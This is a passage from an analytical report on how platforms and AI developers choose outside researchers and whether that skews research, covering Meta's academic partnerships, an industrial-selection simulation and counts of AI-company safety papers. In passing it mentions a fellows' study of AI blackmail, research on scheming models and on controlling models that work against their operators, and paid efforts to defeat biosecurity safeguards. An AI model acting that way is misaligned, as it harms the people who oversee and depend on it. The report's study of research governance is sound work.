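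In the proposal, Longpre and colleagues also answered the objection that researchers could apply to the companies' own access programmes. They said these programmes admit too few kinds of people, provide too little money, and are not independent of the companies' interests. They argued that invited research could not replace research that needed no invitation, though they did not argue that it was worthless.

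In October 2024 the US Copyright Office recommended against exempting this kind of research from the ban on bypassing digital locks. It reasoned that the researchers' difficulties came mostly from companies' control of their own platforms. Even with an exemption, researchers would still have needed developers to promise not to close their accounts.

Since then, developers have mainly added more ways for outside researchers to be invited in. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI each offered up to $25,000 to approved testers who could defeat certain safeguards against biological misuse. Such schemes give testers clear permission to look for failures and reward them for finding them, but the company selects the testers and decides what they test. The embedded placements of 2026 work the same way, with much deeper access for a few organisations. No leading developer appears to have fully adopted the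 technical safe harbour, in which an outside body decides whose accounts to protect.

Developers have good reason to be cautious, because a criminal could pose as a researcher and use a protected account to spend more time looking for weaknesses. They could limit the damage by excluding the most dangerous subjects from the scheme. A study of whether a chatbot gives teenagers harmful diet advice, for example, could embarrass the company as much as research on those subjects, but it needs no access to biological or hacking tools.

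### Telling a security refusal from a self-protective one

The motive for a single refusal is rarely clear, because a company may write "too sensitive" whether it is worried about security or bad press. Written reasons help when they are specific enough to check, such as "this project would copy customers' messages onto a university server" rather than just "security". The FTC was able to correct Facebook's reason because it was specific, but nobody outside OpenAI can test "a significant breach of trust". Transluce's right to report what OpenAI declined would be more useful if OpenAI also had to explain each decision.

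Another check is whether the host treats friendly projects that carry the same risk the same way. Suppose 40 projects need the same raw logs, half to improve a monitor and half to measure its failures. If the host admits 16 of the first 20 but only 8 of the second, a gap at least that large would arise by chance only about 2 per cent of the time. With five projects of each kind, we could conclude almost nothing from four admissions against two. A refusal log, perhaps covering several hosts, would therefore have to run for some time before anyone could use it for this check. For the OpenAI dismissals, the equivalent check is whether the company punished employees who used Signal to talk to outsiders about subjects that could not embarrass it.

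The host should also offer a safer way to answer the same question, such as running the monitoring test on a sealed copy of the system. If it refuses that too, the danger to live systems no longer explains the decision, although a shortage of staff to supervise the researcher still might.

An alternative that a company offers researchers is useful only if it could still produce the answer the company doesn't want. Facebook offered the NYU team a data set on political ads from the three months before the 2020 election. It included only ads that Facebook already counted as political, so it could not show how many political ads Facebook had missed.

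## Meta's academic partnerships: an outside panel in 2018, invited scholars in 2020

While Facebook was shutting out the NYU team, it was working with academics it had agreed to help. The company, which renamed itself Meta in 2021, chose them in two ways. In 2018 it let an outside commission pick the projects, but the researchers then waited almost two years for the main data. In 2020 it worked with 17 invited scholars, who completed large experiments but depended on Meta's staff to learn what they could ask for.

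### Social Science One

After the Cambridge Analytica scandal, Facebook asked Gary King, a political scientist at Harvard, to review its data privately and help it avoid similar mistakes. King told The Harvard Crimson that this could not work because he was "an independent academic". He and Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, designed a different arrangement, which Facebook announced in April 2018, and founded an organisation called Social Science One to run it. Social Science One's first project, on social media and elections, began that July, according to Campus Technology's *Independent Research Commission Makes Facebook Data Available for Academic Study* (2018).

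King and Persily (2019) write in *A New Model for Industry–Academic Partnerships* that companies show consultants everything but insist on approving what they publish, while outside academics can publish freely but see little. To resolve this, they proposed using two groups of scholars. Senior academics on a commission could ask Facebook about its data, products and policies under confidentiality agreements, and in return would give up the right to publish what they learned. Other academics would apply for data in an open competition and could publish without Facebook's approval.

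The commission would also use its inside knowledge to identify questions that Facebook's data could answer, including some that outsiders would not have known to ask. Several independent reviewers would then assess each proposal, a panel of academics would discuss it, and the commission would make the final decision. The Social Science Research Council (SSRC), a nonprofit that supports social scientists, managed applications and peer review. It was also to help form a committee of scholars to develop the research agenda. Eight foundations with different political leanings, including the Charles Koch Foundation and the Omidyar Network, jointly funded the research. Neither the foundations nor Facebook had any say over reviewers or grants.

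Facebook kept some influence. It appointed the first co-chairs together with the foundations, and the general topic needed its agreement. It could also step in if a project would break the law, interfere with a lawsuit, violate privacy or harm Facebook's competitive standing. The last ground is broad, since almost any bad news about a product could help a competitor.

Even on paper, the choice of topic gave the panel more freedom to study Facebook's effects on society than to study its conduct. The partnership grew out of concern about foreign influence on the 2016 US election and the Brexit referendum, but Facebook's description of the topic made the research "entirely prospective", about its effect on upcoming elections. That wording ruled out proposals to investigate what Facebook had done in 2016 before any reviewer read them. King and Persily wrote that few companies would help with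 research designed solely to evaluate their own actions, although they expected some bad news to come out anyway.

### The data arrive late

By August 2019, 16 months after the announcement, Facebook had still not delivered the data it had promised. At least five of the eight foundations gave it a deadline and threatened to pull out, because researchers could do little with their grants without the data. Facebook released the main data set in February 2020. It covered about 38 million web links shared on Facebook, with counts of how many users in different groups had seen or shared each one.

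Much of the delay came from a dispute over privacy. Facebook decided to add random errors to the counts so that nobody could work out what any individual had done, a technique called differential privacy. If the errors were typically about 1,000 views in either direction, a link with two million views would hardly change, but one that 800 pensioners in Ohio had seen might appear to have minus 200 views. *Identifying and addressing data asymmetries so as to enable (better) science* describes researchers' frustration at the loss of detail and warns that altering the data could introduce significant biases.

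Facebook had good reason to be careful, because a second leak through academics after Cambridge Analytica would have been hard to defend. King and Persily had also recommended differential privacy for some data, while acknowledging that its effect on statistical analysis was still being worked out. The technique suited some research questions much better than others. Noisy counts could be enough to study the most popular stories in the country, but a researcher studying a small campaign aimed at one group of voters might find nothing usable.

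A worse problem emerged later, when Facebook admitted that it had accidentally left out American users with no detectable political leaning, who were almost half its users in the country. It had already sent the faulty data to at least 110 researchers. Suppose, for example, that the two groups were the same size, and that 40 per cent of users with a known leaning saw a false story, compared with 10 per cent of the others. The data would show 40 per cent when the true figure was 25. Peer review of the proposals could not have prevented this error, and only Facebook could supply the missing data.

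This strongly suggests that choosing the researchers gives an outside panel little power while the host controls whether they get what they need. The commission could approve an excellent project, but it could not make Facebook provide the data. An AI developer could likewise admit every fellow a panel chose and then take a year to arrange their permissions.

Still, the outside bodies had some power. Social Science One was required to tell the public, without asking Facebook, if the company broke its side of the agreement. In December 2019 its co-chairs and European committee complained publicly about inadequate access, and the main data set arrived two months later. The complaint and the foundations' threat may have sped up the release, although Facebook had been working on the privacy problem for some time. A researcher turned away by an ordinary corporate programme would have had no outside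 body to complain on her behalf.

Levi and Rajala (2020), in *Alternatives to Social Science One*, considered the arrangement reasonable for highly sensitive data about individuals but possibly too elaborate for other kinds.

### Seventeen scholars for the 2020 election

Facebook (2020) announced the second partnership in August 2020. Talia Stroud of the University of Texas at Austin and Joshua Tucker of New York University led the academic side. Both already chaired committees of Social Science One, which had helped to start the project. They invited 15 colleagues, and Meta could not veto their choices. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues explain in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State*, one of the project's later papers, that the original members had expertise in social media and politics and had previously been involved with Social Science One.

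There was no open competition this time, so academics whom Stroud and Tucker did not think of could not apply. Facebook had not chosen the 17, but it had helped to choose the first heads of the organisation they came from. Michael Wagner, a professor at the University of Wisconsin-Madison who observed the whole project, told Hendrix (2023) in an interview, *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*, that using this group was efficient, but that one could argue Meta had already vetted its members. He added that some of them were longtime critics of the company, which makes it hard to believe that Meta had arranged a friendly team.

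The academics began proposing research ideas in March 2020. The ideas had to concern the effect of Facebook and Instagram on the coming election, and Meta's researchers commented on whether each was feasible. The group settled on misinformation and knowledge, polarisation, political participation, and trust in democratic institutions. Each paper had a few academics as "core authors", who had the final say on its plan and text if they and Meta's researchers disagreed.

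| Decision | Social Science One | 2020 election studies |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the researchers | The commission, after open competition and peer review | Stroud and Tucker, by invitation |
| Who proposed questions | The commission and applicants | The academics, with comments from Meta's researchers |
| Who paid | Eight foundations | Meta paid the research costs; the academics took nothing |
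| Who held the raw data | Facebook | Meta |
| What the host could stop | Projects that raised legal, privacy or competitive problems | Studies that failed a legal, privacy or feasibility review |

Meta carried out its reviews before anyone analysed data. Afterwards it could ask only for the removal of confidential or personal information, and could not block a paper because of its results. The feasibility review gave Meta the most room to influence the research questions, because an outside lawyer could check whether a study would break a privacy law, but only Meta's engineers knew whether they could extract a particular set of records in time.

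The researchers also preregistered every study, recording its hypotheses and planned analysis in advance. If a plan listed eight outcomes and the paper reported only the six that looked good for Meta, any reader could notice. But preregistration doesn't protect against agenda skew, which would affect which studies get planned at all.

The academics' decision to take no money limited their access to data. According to Wagner, academics who work with social media companies often become temporary employees, and the company then lets them use its raw data. The 17 refused to do this, so Meta's staff ran most of the analyses, while the academics checked the code and watched some results appear on a shared screen. The decision also limited who could take part. A professor whose university can pay for research assistants can work unpaid for years, but Wagner doubted that researchers in many other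 countries could afford to.

### An experiment with the news feed

One of the first experiments, published in *Science* in July 2023, tested a popular proposal for reducing polarisation on Facebook. An algorithm normally decides which posts users see first, and some critics wanted the company to go back to showing the newest first.

The team recruited adult US users through invitations at the top of their feeds and randomly assigned them to keep the usual algorithm or get a chronological feed for three months around the election. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) summarises the results. On Facebook, the chronological feed cut the share of posts from politically like-minded sources from 53.7 to 48.1 per cent and the share from politically opposed sources from 20.7 to 18.7 per cent. It reduced uncivil content by almost half but raised the share of content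 from untrustworthy sources by more than two-thirds.

These are large changes in what people saw, but the researchers found no significant effect on polarisation, political knowledge or reported turnout. The result was good for Meta, but it doesn't rule out harm from the algorithm, because three months may be too short to change political attitudes that people have held for years. Wagner thought an election campaign was probably the least likely time to find a fall in polarisation. Ideally, he would have started almost two years earlier, but the partnership began only in spring 2020, and the team was rushing to get its studies approved in time.

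### Independence by permission

Wagner's job was to report publicly on whether Meta had steered the research. He observed more than 500 hours of meetings, conducted dozens of interviews, and could read emails, drafts and the project's governing documents. In "Independence by Permission", published in *Science*, he called the studies rigorous, transparent and ethical, and considered their results trustworthy. He also wrote that the project should not be a model for future work between companies and academics, because the researchers were independent only as far as Meta allowed.

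Meta kept its main promises about the studies it agreed to. *How Facebook does (and doesn’t) shape political views*, from the University of Wisconsin-Madison, reproduces a press account that emphasizes this. This is consistent with Wagner's criticism, which was mostly about how the group arrived at those studies.

Some academics wanted to invent new features and test whether they made users less polarised or better informed. Meta refused, so the experiments could only remove or rearrange things that Facebook already had. If an experiment had shown that a cheap new feature reduced polarisation by a fifth, people would have asked why Meta had not introduced it. But Meta may have refused simply to spare its engineers the work, and building a new feature in a few months before an election would have been risky.

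Meta's knowledge of its own data had a subtler effect. One team wanted to know who was connected to whom on Facebook, but Meta would not provide this for individual users. After *Science* accepted the team's paper, one of the academics said it was a pity they hadn't had the network data. A Meta researcher replied that they could have used it. When the academic objected that Meta had said no, the researcher explained that another team in the project was using different kinds of network data.

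Wagner could not tell whether Meta had held something back or the two sides had misunderstood each other. Former Meta employees had told him that the company's researchers would answer a precise question truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer more. He did find them eager to help with statistical methods. Whatever the reason, the paper lacked a useful analysis because its authors had not known exactly what to ask for.

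Meta's researchers also influenced which studies came out first. They recommended starting with the experiments, which they had privately told Wagner were the least likely to find large effects. The first results led to headlines suggesting that Facebook had not ruined politics. But experiments were also the quickest to analyse and the easiest to publish in a leading journal, and the academics agreed to the order. Wagner pointed out that the project could have started with a broad study of the information circulating on Facebook, which its lead author needed for a tenure decision.

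Meta said in *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) that the academics had "full operational and intellectual independence". This is accurate for how they interpreted their results, but it overstates their control over what they studied. Meta also presented the first papers as further evidence that its platforms' main features do not by themselves cause harmful polarisation. Both *Science* and Wagner thought this went beyond the papers' findings.

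### What an observer can add

The public would probably never have heard about the missing network data without Wagner. Readers could not have learned of it from the preregistered plans, and the authors had little reason to describe an awkward conversation in a paper about something else. An observer can record the questions researchers drop as well as those they pursue, so observation is one of the few safeguards aimed directly at agenda skew.

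It also helped that Wagner was not an author and did not need Meta's data for a study of his own. None of the placements that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in 2026 appears to have a separate observer, so the assessors have to report on their own access.

Wagner's role had limits too. Facebook had invited him, and another company might look for someone less critical. He could watch what Meta's researchers did but could not know which useful facts they left out. His report came three years after the project began, too late to add a question about the 2020 election. A short public note after the planning stage, listing the ideas the group had dropped and why, might have been more useful to the academics than a thorough report in 2023.

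### Emergency changes to the feed

A later dispute concerned the feed experiment. Around the election, Facebook introduced temporary "break the glass" measures to slow the spread of misinformation. A December 2024 paper from the project suggests that they were powerful. Iyer reports that views of widely shared posts labelled as misinformation by fact-checkers fell to almost nothing in the two weeks before the election, at about the time the measures began.

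In a letter to *Science* in September 2024, Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues argued that emergency measures had reduced misinformation in Facebook's algorithmic feed while it was serving as the control group in an experiment on chronological feeds. Readers might therefore overestimate how well Facebook's usual algorithm protects people from misinformation compared with a chronological feed.

A made-up example shows how large the difference could be. Suppose 4.4 per cent of posts in the chronological feed came from untrustworthy sources, compared with 2.6 per cent in the algorithmic feed under the emergency measures. The chronological feed would look 69 per cent worse. If the algorithmic feed's figure was 4 per cent in normal times, the chronological feed would then be only 10 per cent worse.

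The researchers stood by their results, and the experiment remains a fair comparison of the two feeds as they were in late 2020. In Meta's defence, it had publicly announced some of its emergency steps in November 2020. The criticism is stronger for the finding on untrustworthy sources than for the one on polarisation, although a less tightly controlled algorithm might have affected attitudes more.

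To settle the matter, the team would have needed a third group of users whose feeds had no emergency measures. Only Meta could have created one, and it would have had a good ethical reason to refuse, because that would have meant showing people more false claims about an election for the sake of a cleaner experiment. But only Meta decided when the measures started and stopped, so the academics had little control over what their control group saw.

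According to Giglietto, in *What did we learn about political communication from the Meta2020 partnership?*, the political scientist Kevin Munger admires the studies' quality but argues that platforms change too quickly for anyone to repeat them, and that regulators should make platforms measure and disclose their own effects. The public would get results sooner, but the company would again choose how to look for harm unless the regulator specified the tests.

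European rules have since taken the vetting of researchers away from the platforms. But Casas, Dagher and O'Loughlin (2025) warn in *How do we get platforms to share data with independent researchers?* that platforms have strong incentives to comply only partly, which was also the weakness of the 2018 scheme.

### Later results from the partnership

The project has continued to publish. For *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election* (2024), Allcott, Gentzkow, Mason and their colleagues paid some users $150 to leave Facebook or Instagram for the six weeks before the election, and found no significant effect on polarisation or turnout. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) ran a similar experiment that removed political ads from some users' feeds, and again found no detectable effect on either. Other researchers can check some of this work by applying for the data, which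 ICPSR announced in *Data from U.S. 2020 Presidential Election Facebook and Instagram Study Now Available*.

A result less welcome to Meta came in April 2025, when the team reported in a working paper that people who left Facebook for six weeks were slightly happier and less anxious or depressed than those who stayed. The improvement was 0.06 standard deviations, roughly enough to move a person from the 50th to the 52nd percentile. The effect of leaving Instagram was smaller and not statistically significant after adjusting for the number of outcomes tested.

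Even a small effect could be awkward for a company with so many users, but Allcott and colleagues report that Meta asked for no changes to the paper. Users' mood was not among the four subjects the partnership chose in 2020, but the academics added three questions about it to their surveys, so they had at least some freedom to go beyond the agreed agenda.

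## Does the host's choice skew research? A model and the measurements

Meta let Allcott and colleagues publish an unwelcome finding about users' mood, but one example can't show whether hosts generally avoid unwelcome questions. Answering that would require looking at many projects, including some that never started. Two philosophers have used a simulation to explain how a company could skew a whole field's research without pressuring anyone. Other researchers have measured which subjects company-linked scientists study in medicine, social media and AI.

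### Honest researchers and a dangerous drug

In the 1980s many doctors prescribed drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats, on the theory that this would prevent heart attacks. In 1989 a large randomised trial showed that the drugs made patients more likely to die. By one estimate the drugs killed tens of thousands of people, and possibly hundreds of thousands. *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (Holman and Bruner, 2017) argues that drug companies misled the field mainly by choosing which researchers to fund.

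Researchers disagreed about how to test the drugs. Bernard Lown of Harvard, who had proposed the theory, warned that they could endanger some patients, and his group judged the drugs by whether patients survived. Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle instead measured whether the drugs suppressed irregular beats. Their method took weeks, while a survival study took years and cost far more.

The companies funded researchers who used the quick method. With that money, the researchers published a great deal, wrote textbooks and sat on the US drug regulator's advisory panels, and their method gradually became the standard one. Morganroth had held the same views before any company paid him, so he could honestly say that the money had not changed his mind. Winkle changed his mind after he noticed a potentially deadly side effect. He began testing the drugs more rigorously, and the companies cancelled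 his contracts.

Holman and Bruner call this industrial selection. It happens only when researchers differ in their methods, their field rewards the most productive, and a sponsor can choose whom to support. AI safety seems to meet all three conditions. Researchers disagree about what is worth testing, a good paper helps them get their next job, and developers choose which fellows to host.

### How the simulation works

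The companies' money may still have influenced heart researchers without their noticing. To rule this out, Holman and Bruner built a computer simulation, based on earlier work by the philosopher Kevin Zollman, in which funding cannot affect what anyone believes about the evidence.

Twenty simulated researchers compare two treatments. In the drug example, leaving patients untreated works 50 per cent of the time and the drug works 45 per cent, but the researchers don't know this. In each round, every researcher runs between 50 and 100 trials of whichever treatment she currently thinks is better. She then revises her opinion based on her own results and those of the colleagues she is in contact with, using Bayes's rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence.

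The researchers' methods differ, as they did in heart medicine. One researcher might count a steadier heartbeat as a success, while another counts only survival. The simulation therefore gives each researcher her own success rate for each treatment, drawn at random from a bell curve around the true rate. If the curve is wide, some researchers' methods will make the drug look better than no treatment, and those researchers will report this in good faith.

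In each round there is also a 2 per cent chance that one researcher leaves and a newcomer replaces her. The newcomer copies the method of a remaining researcher, and is more likely to copy one who runs more trials. A researcher who runs 10 per cent of the remaining group's trials has a 10 per cent chance of being copied.

The sponsor funds only researchers whose methods overstate the drug's success rate by more than a set margin. With a margin of three percentage points, it funds anyone whose method gives the drug a success rate above 48 per cent. The funding pays for extra trials, up to 100 a round in the most generous version. If everyone ran 75 trials and one researcher received money for 100 more, her chance of training the next newcomer would rise from about 5 to 11 per cent. Her results would also carry more weight with her colleagues.

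Even without a sponsor, the group settled on the better treatment less often when its methods varied more. Sponsorship reduced the group's success further, and the reduction grew with the amount of money. When every researcher used the same method, sponsorship did no harm because the sponsor had nobody to favour.

Holman and Bruner then added a public funder that supported anyone above 75 trials a round. A researcher who could run 60 trials alone would qualify once the sponsor had paid for 20 more, while an unsponsored colleague who could run 70 would not. The public money therefore reinforced the sponsor's choices and made the group less reliable. It helped only when the funder ignored trials that the sponsor had paid for. A foundation that gives grants to the AI safety researchers with the best publication records could make the same mistake, because a former fellow may owe her record partly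 to a developer's mentors and computing budget.

The simulated sponsor has an unrealistic advantage, since it knows exactly how each researcher's method will turn out. *Epistemic diversity and industrial selection bias* (Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto, 2023) removes this advantage. Its sponsor initially knows nothing about the 100 scientists and learns only from the results of those it funds, over 400 rounds. The sponsor still disrupted agreement on the truth, and when methods varied widely it could move the group to the wrong conclusion. This was harder when a second funder chose scientists at random. An AI developer probably falls between the two kinds of sponsor, because it has read an applicant's earlier papers and has watched her work for months by the time it offers her a job.

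Both simulations deal with a single question that has a right answer, and the sponsor favours some ways of answering it. According to Wagner, Meta's staff did something similar in 2020 when they recommended starting with the experiments they thought least likely to find large effects. The simulations don't cover the choice among questions, and a field can neglect a subject even if it gets every answer right. We cannot use the simulations to estimate the size of any effect among AI developers, because nobody has fitted them to data on real fellowships. But they do show that research can be skewed even if a host's researchers are honest.

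### One hundred proposals

The same kind of selection can affect which questions get studied. In an invented example, a host receives 100 sound proposals, 30 of them on inconvenient questions. It accepts 3 of those 30 (10 per cent) and 14 of the other 70 (20 per cent). Inconvenient questions therefore make up 30 per cent of the proposals but only 17.6 per cent of the accepted projects.

Next year's applicants look at the list of projects and infer which kind the host is more likely to accept. Someone with a good idea of each kind will sensibly submit the ordinary one, which has twice the chance of acceptance. If only 20 of the next 100 proposals are inconvenient and the host accepts each kind at the same rates as before, it takes 16 ordinary projects and two inconvenient ones. Inconvenient projects then make up 11.1 per cent of those accepted.

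| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Inconvenient proposals out of 100 | 30 | 20 |
| Inconvenient projects accepted | 3 | 2 |
| Other projects accepted | 14 | 16 |
| Inconvenient share of accepted projects | 17.6% | 11.1% |

Even if the host had accepted both kinds of proposal at the same rate in the second year, the share would have been only 20 per cent, because applicants had already withdrawn a third of their inconvenient ideas. An outside reviewer who checked only that year's decisions would miss most of the fall in the share.

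The host may turn down inconvenient projects without meaning to avoid them. Such projects may need more sensitive records, or a kind of mentor the company is short of. The effect on the research agenda is the same, although the remedy would be different. The public loses little if a university takes up a rejected project, as one might with a study of chatbots and loneliness, but no university could take up the monitoring test, because only the developer has the records.

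Selection could also build up over time through hiring. More than a third of Anthropic's past fellows joined the company, and some may mentor new fellows. If they pitch projects like their own, they would pass on their kind of research to newcomers, as the teachers do in Holman and Bruner's simulation. Hiring could have the opposite effect if the company hired people who had embarrassed it and let them mentor.

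### What sponsors pay to study in health

Most of the evidence on sponsors and research topics comes from health. Alice Fabbri and colleagues searched for every study, in any field, of how industry sponsorship influences the choice of research questions. Their search ran to September 2017 and found 36 articles. Nineteen compared the topics of studies with different sponsors and, according to the University of Sydney (2018), where Fabbri worked, showed that industry tends to favour research on things it can sell. Seven drew on companies' internal documents, and ten used surveys or interviews with researchers.

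The internal documents are the best evidence of motive. They revealed strategies for reshaping whole fields by giving priority to topics that supported a company's legal and policy positions. But outsiders seldom get to read such documents. *The ‘snowball effect’* recounts how American lawsuits in the 1990s led to the release of more than 70 million pages of tobacco companies' files. An industry whose files end up in court is also likely to have behaved badly, so these studies may make sponsors in general look worse than they are.

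*The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* describes another study by Fabbri and colleagues, of projects that food companies sponsored. On the causes of conditions such as obesity and diabetes, 40 per cent of the projects looked at lack of exercise and only 10 per cent at highly processed food. Exercise does matter for health, and each of those projects may have been sound, but a food company would rather fund research on inactivity than on processed food. The size of the skew depends on how independently funded researchers divide their time between the two subjects.

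Lisa Bero, who worked on the review of 36 articles, later said that sponsors' research agendas rarely align with public health, according to the National Academies' *Sponsor Influences on the Quality and Independence of Health Research* (2023). Other researchers disagree about how far company ties change what academics study. *Whose shoulders is health research standing on?* cites studies that found a skew towards private needs and others that found no significant one. It also points out that surveys are limited because researchers may not notice what influenced their choice of subject.

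The review is good evidence that sponsored research has a different mix of topics, but weaker evidence of how the difference arises. It compares finished studies, which can't show whether a company turned down awkward proposals or never received any.

### Company ties in social media research

Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026), in *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, examined 295 papers on social media from *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and several of their sister journals. They looked for funding, joint work or employment that linked the papers' authors to Meta, X, Google or Microsoft, and counted links recent enough to fall under the journal's disclosure rules, which go back three to five years. They found a link in 49 per cent of the papers, but a reader could have discovered one from the paper itself in only 20 per cent.

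To compare topics, the study grouped papers that cited similar sources, which produced five clusters. If company ties were unrelated to topic, about half the papers in each cluster would have had a tie. This was roughly true of research on mental health, political behaviour and social networks. Ties were more common than expected in research on the sharing of misinformation, and scarce in research on platform dynamics.

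The misinformation papers more often described experiments on people who share false headlines. The papers on platform dynamics dealt more with how a network's structure affects what happens on it. A social media company would presumably rather learn that falsehoods spread because of careless users than because of its own design. Bak-Coleman and colleagues suspect that industry ties draw attention away from products and towards consumers, but acknowledge that they cannot show this definitively.

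This pattern does not fit well with the innocent explanation that researchers work with companies to get data. A researcher can test who believes a false headline with an online survey and no help from any company, but she would most need that help to study how a platform works. On the other hand, Twitter gave academics cheap access to public posts for years, so many of those who studied networks may not have needed a company partner either.

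Bak-Coleman and colleagues also added up the years in which each author had funding from, or worked with, each company. A tenth of authors accounted for 79 per cent of the total. Authors with six or more papers in these journals almost always had a tie, and about a third of the papers edited by academics had an editor with one. Years of industrial selection might produce this pattern by moving sponsored researchers into senior positions, but we would also see it if companies simply approached people who were already prominent.

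Their count probably misses many ties. When they checked editors' CVs, they found that public records showed only 14 per cent of the years in which a company had funded an editor. If the missing ties are spread evenly across topics, the true gaps between them are probably larger than measured. But the sample comes only from leading journals, and a tie is a loose measure. An author who once had a Google grant counts as linked even if her paper is about Facebook and Google never saw it.

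### Safety papers from AI companies

*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) sorted by topic 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Better use of human feedback in training accounted for 39 per cent of the papers, and interpretability for 24 per cent. Only one paper was mainly about model organisms (deliberately faulty models), and none was mainly about controlling models that might work against their operators.

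Delaney and colleagues also considered how each subject would affect a company's reputation, its dealings with regulators and the usefulness of its products. Research on human feedback makes chatbots more helpful and less offensive, so it benefits a company commercially. Research on model organisms has nearly the opposite effect. It could alarm the public, strengthen the case for regulation and make a company more likely to lose a negligence suit by showing that it knew how its models could go wrong. They expected the subject to remain unattractive to companies in general.

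But Anthropic's researchers had pioneered this kind of work, and Delaney and colleagues noted that the company might continue it against its apparent incentives. The company did continue, and by 2026 it was offering its safety fellows projects on both model organisms and control. So a company's commercial interests don't reliably predict what it will let people study, at least when its staff care about a subject.

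The figures describe an earlier period and cover only published work. Companies have good reasons to keep some safety research private, such as to avoid helping criminals get round a safeguard. Delaney and colleagues also had no comparison group. The low share of papers on model organisms, one in 80, would be unremarkable if university researchers had published a similar share.

Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) make such a comparison in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, by authors at five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. They counted a paper with half its authors at OpenAI as half an OpenAI paper, which reduced the totals to 1,527 for the companies and 3,578 for the universities. They then used an AI model to pick out 1,178 papers on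 safety and reliability and sort them by subject.

The companies' safety work focused on aligning and testing models, mostly before release. University researchers paid much more attention to ethics and bias. Strauss and colleagues then searched titles and abstracts for words related to risks in real use, such as "misinformation", "persuasive" and "hallucinations". Only 4 per cent of company papers and 6 per cent of university papers matched, and they conclude that companies severely neglect these risks.

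Their counts support a milder conclusion once we divide them by each group's output.

| Subject of the search | University papers | Share of university output | Company papers | Share of company output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 53 | 1.5% | 9 | 0.6% |
| Misinformation | 53 | 1.5% | 8 | 0.5% |
| Finance | 36 | 1.0% | 9 | 0.6% |
| Accuracy | 28 | 0.8% | 24 | 1.6% |
| Influence on behaviour | 16 | 0.4% | 6 | 0.4% |
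| Commercial uses | 16 | 0.4% | 5 | 0.3% |
| Disclosure and auditing | 15 | 0.4% | 7 | 0.5% |
| Copyright | 3 | 0.1% | 2 | 0.1% |

Medicine and misinformation account for the whole gap. In the other six subjects together, the companies' share was slightly higher than the universities', at about 3.5 per cent compared with 3.2. Universities often have medical schools, so they would be expected to publish more on medicine. Avoidance is a more plausible explanation for the gap in misinformation research, since a company may not want to publicise how well its model writes propaganda.

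The companies devoted twice as large a share of their papers to accuracy as the universities did. Invented facts and faulty code embarrass a developer, but they also annoy its customers, so it has good reason to work on them. This fits what Fabbri and colleagues found in other industries, and it suggests that a company may be willing to study a flaw if it can sell the fix.

The keyword search is crude because it finds papers that mention a subject whether or not they look for harm. Strauss and colleagues themselves classified only 26 per cent of the medical papers and 18 per cent of the finance papers as being about safety or reliability. They also left out system cards, the reports that developers publish with new models, where companies report many of their tests for persuasion and other risks. Safety and reliability made up 16 per cent of the companies' papers, compared with 12 per cent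 of the universities'.

Both studies mainly describe work by companies' own staff. Fellows at Anthropic choose from projects that staff pitch, so staff interests are relevant to what hosted researchers do. But we can't tell from the studies whether fellows' agendas are more or less critical than their mentors'.

### Other reasons for the differences

Companies may focus on research that only they can do. Few universities can train a frontier model, so it makes sense for a developer's researchers to work on training and leave other subjects to academics. Delaney and colleagues wrote their paper partly to help funders plan such a division of labour. If outsiders reliably covered whatever the companies left out, a lopsided agenda at each company would do little harm.

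This explains some subjects better than others. Delaney and colleagues point out that academics are well placed to do interpretability research because it doesn't require the largest models, yet companies devoted nearly a quarter of their safety papers to it. Only companies hold the full records of how people use their products, yet they published proportionally less than universities on misinformation. They may well study these records privately to improve their products and see no reason to write a paper, but people outside the company can't learn from research they never see.

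University papers are a poor guide to what researchers with inside access would study if the host did not choose, because academics avoid questions they have no means of answering. For example, hardly any would plan a study of a developer's missed alerts without the developer's logs. If few university papers address such questions, a company's output can look balanced by comparison even when the company has rejected such projects.

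Researchers also choose their hosts. Strauss and colleagues attribute the companies' priorities partly to commercial motives and partly to a school of thought whose members worry most about catastrophes from future AI. Someone who holds that view may apply to Anthropic because she wants to study scheming models, while someone who cares about copyright may never consider applying. The host could treat every proposal fairly and still host few projects on copyright. An independent panel choosing from the same proposals would not change this.

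*The 'snowball effect'* notes that there has been little research on how researchers decide whether to seek industry money, even in well-studied industries such as tobacco. A host also influences who applies through the subjects it lists and the people it has hired before. The companies stayed with Winkle only as long as he agreed with them, which suggests that agreement between researcher and sponsor does not always come from personal preference alone.

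### When hosted work embarrasses the host

Some hosted researchers have produced results that must have been unwelcome to their hosts, as Anthropic's fellows did with their blackmail study. In the heart-drug disaster, many researchers with industry funding helped lead the trial that finally exposed the danger. These cases show that a company's support does not always keep researchers silent.

Accepted projects that are inconvenient for the host are weaker evidence against a partial skew than against a total one. In the invented example, the host accepts three inconvenient projects in the first year, and any of them could make headlines. An even-handed host with 17 places would have accepted about five. Nobody reading the project list would notice that two were missing, and the host could cite the other three as proof of its openness. The proportion of such projects is what matters, so a few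 striking examples on either side do not settle much.

Even the proportion can mislead if it combines all inconvenient questions, because a host might accept many about models in general and very few about its own conduct.

### The proposals that nobody has counted

Delaney, Strauss, Bak-Coleman and their colleagues all counted finished papers, not rejected proposals. A shortage of inconvenient papers could therefore come from the researcher's choice of subject, the host's selection, any narrowing of the project or the decision to publish.

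To isolate the effect of the host's selection, a researcher would need every proposal a programme received in a year. Before the host made its decisions, outside reviewers could mark which proposals were sound, which concerned questions inconvenient to the host, and what access each one needed. Among sound proposals with similar access needs, the researcher could then compare the acceptance rates of inconvenient proposals and the rest. This would address most rival explanations, because all the applicants would have wanted to work with the host, and academics' lack of data could not explain a difference.

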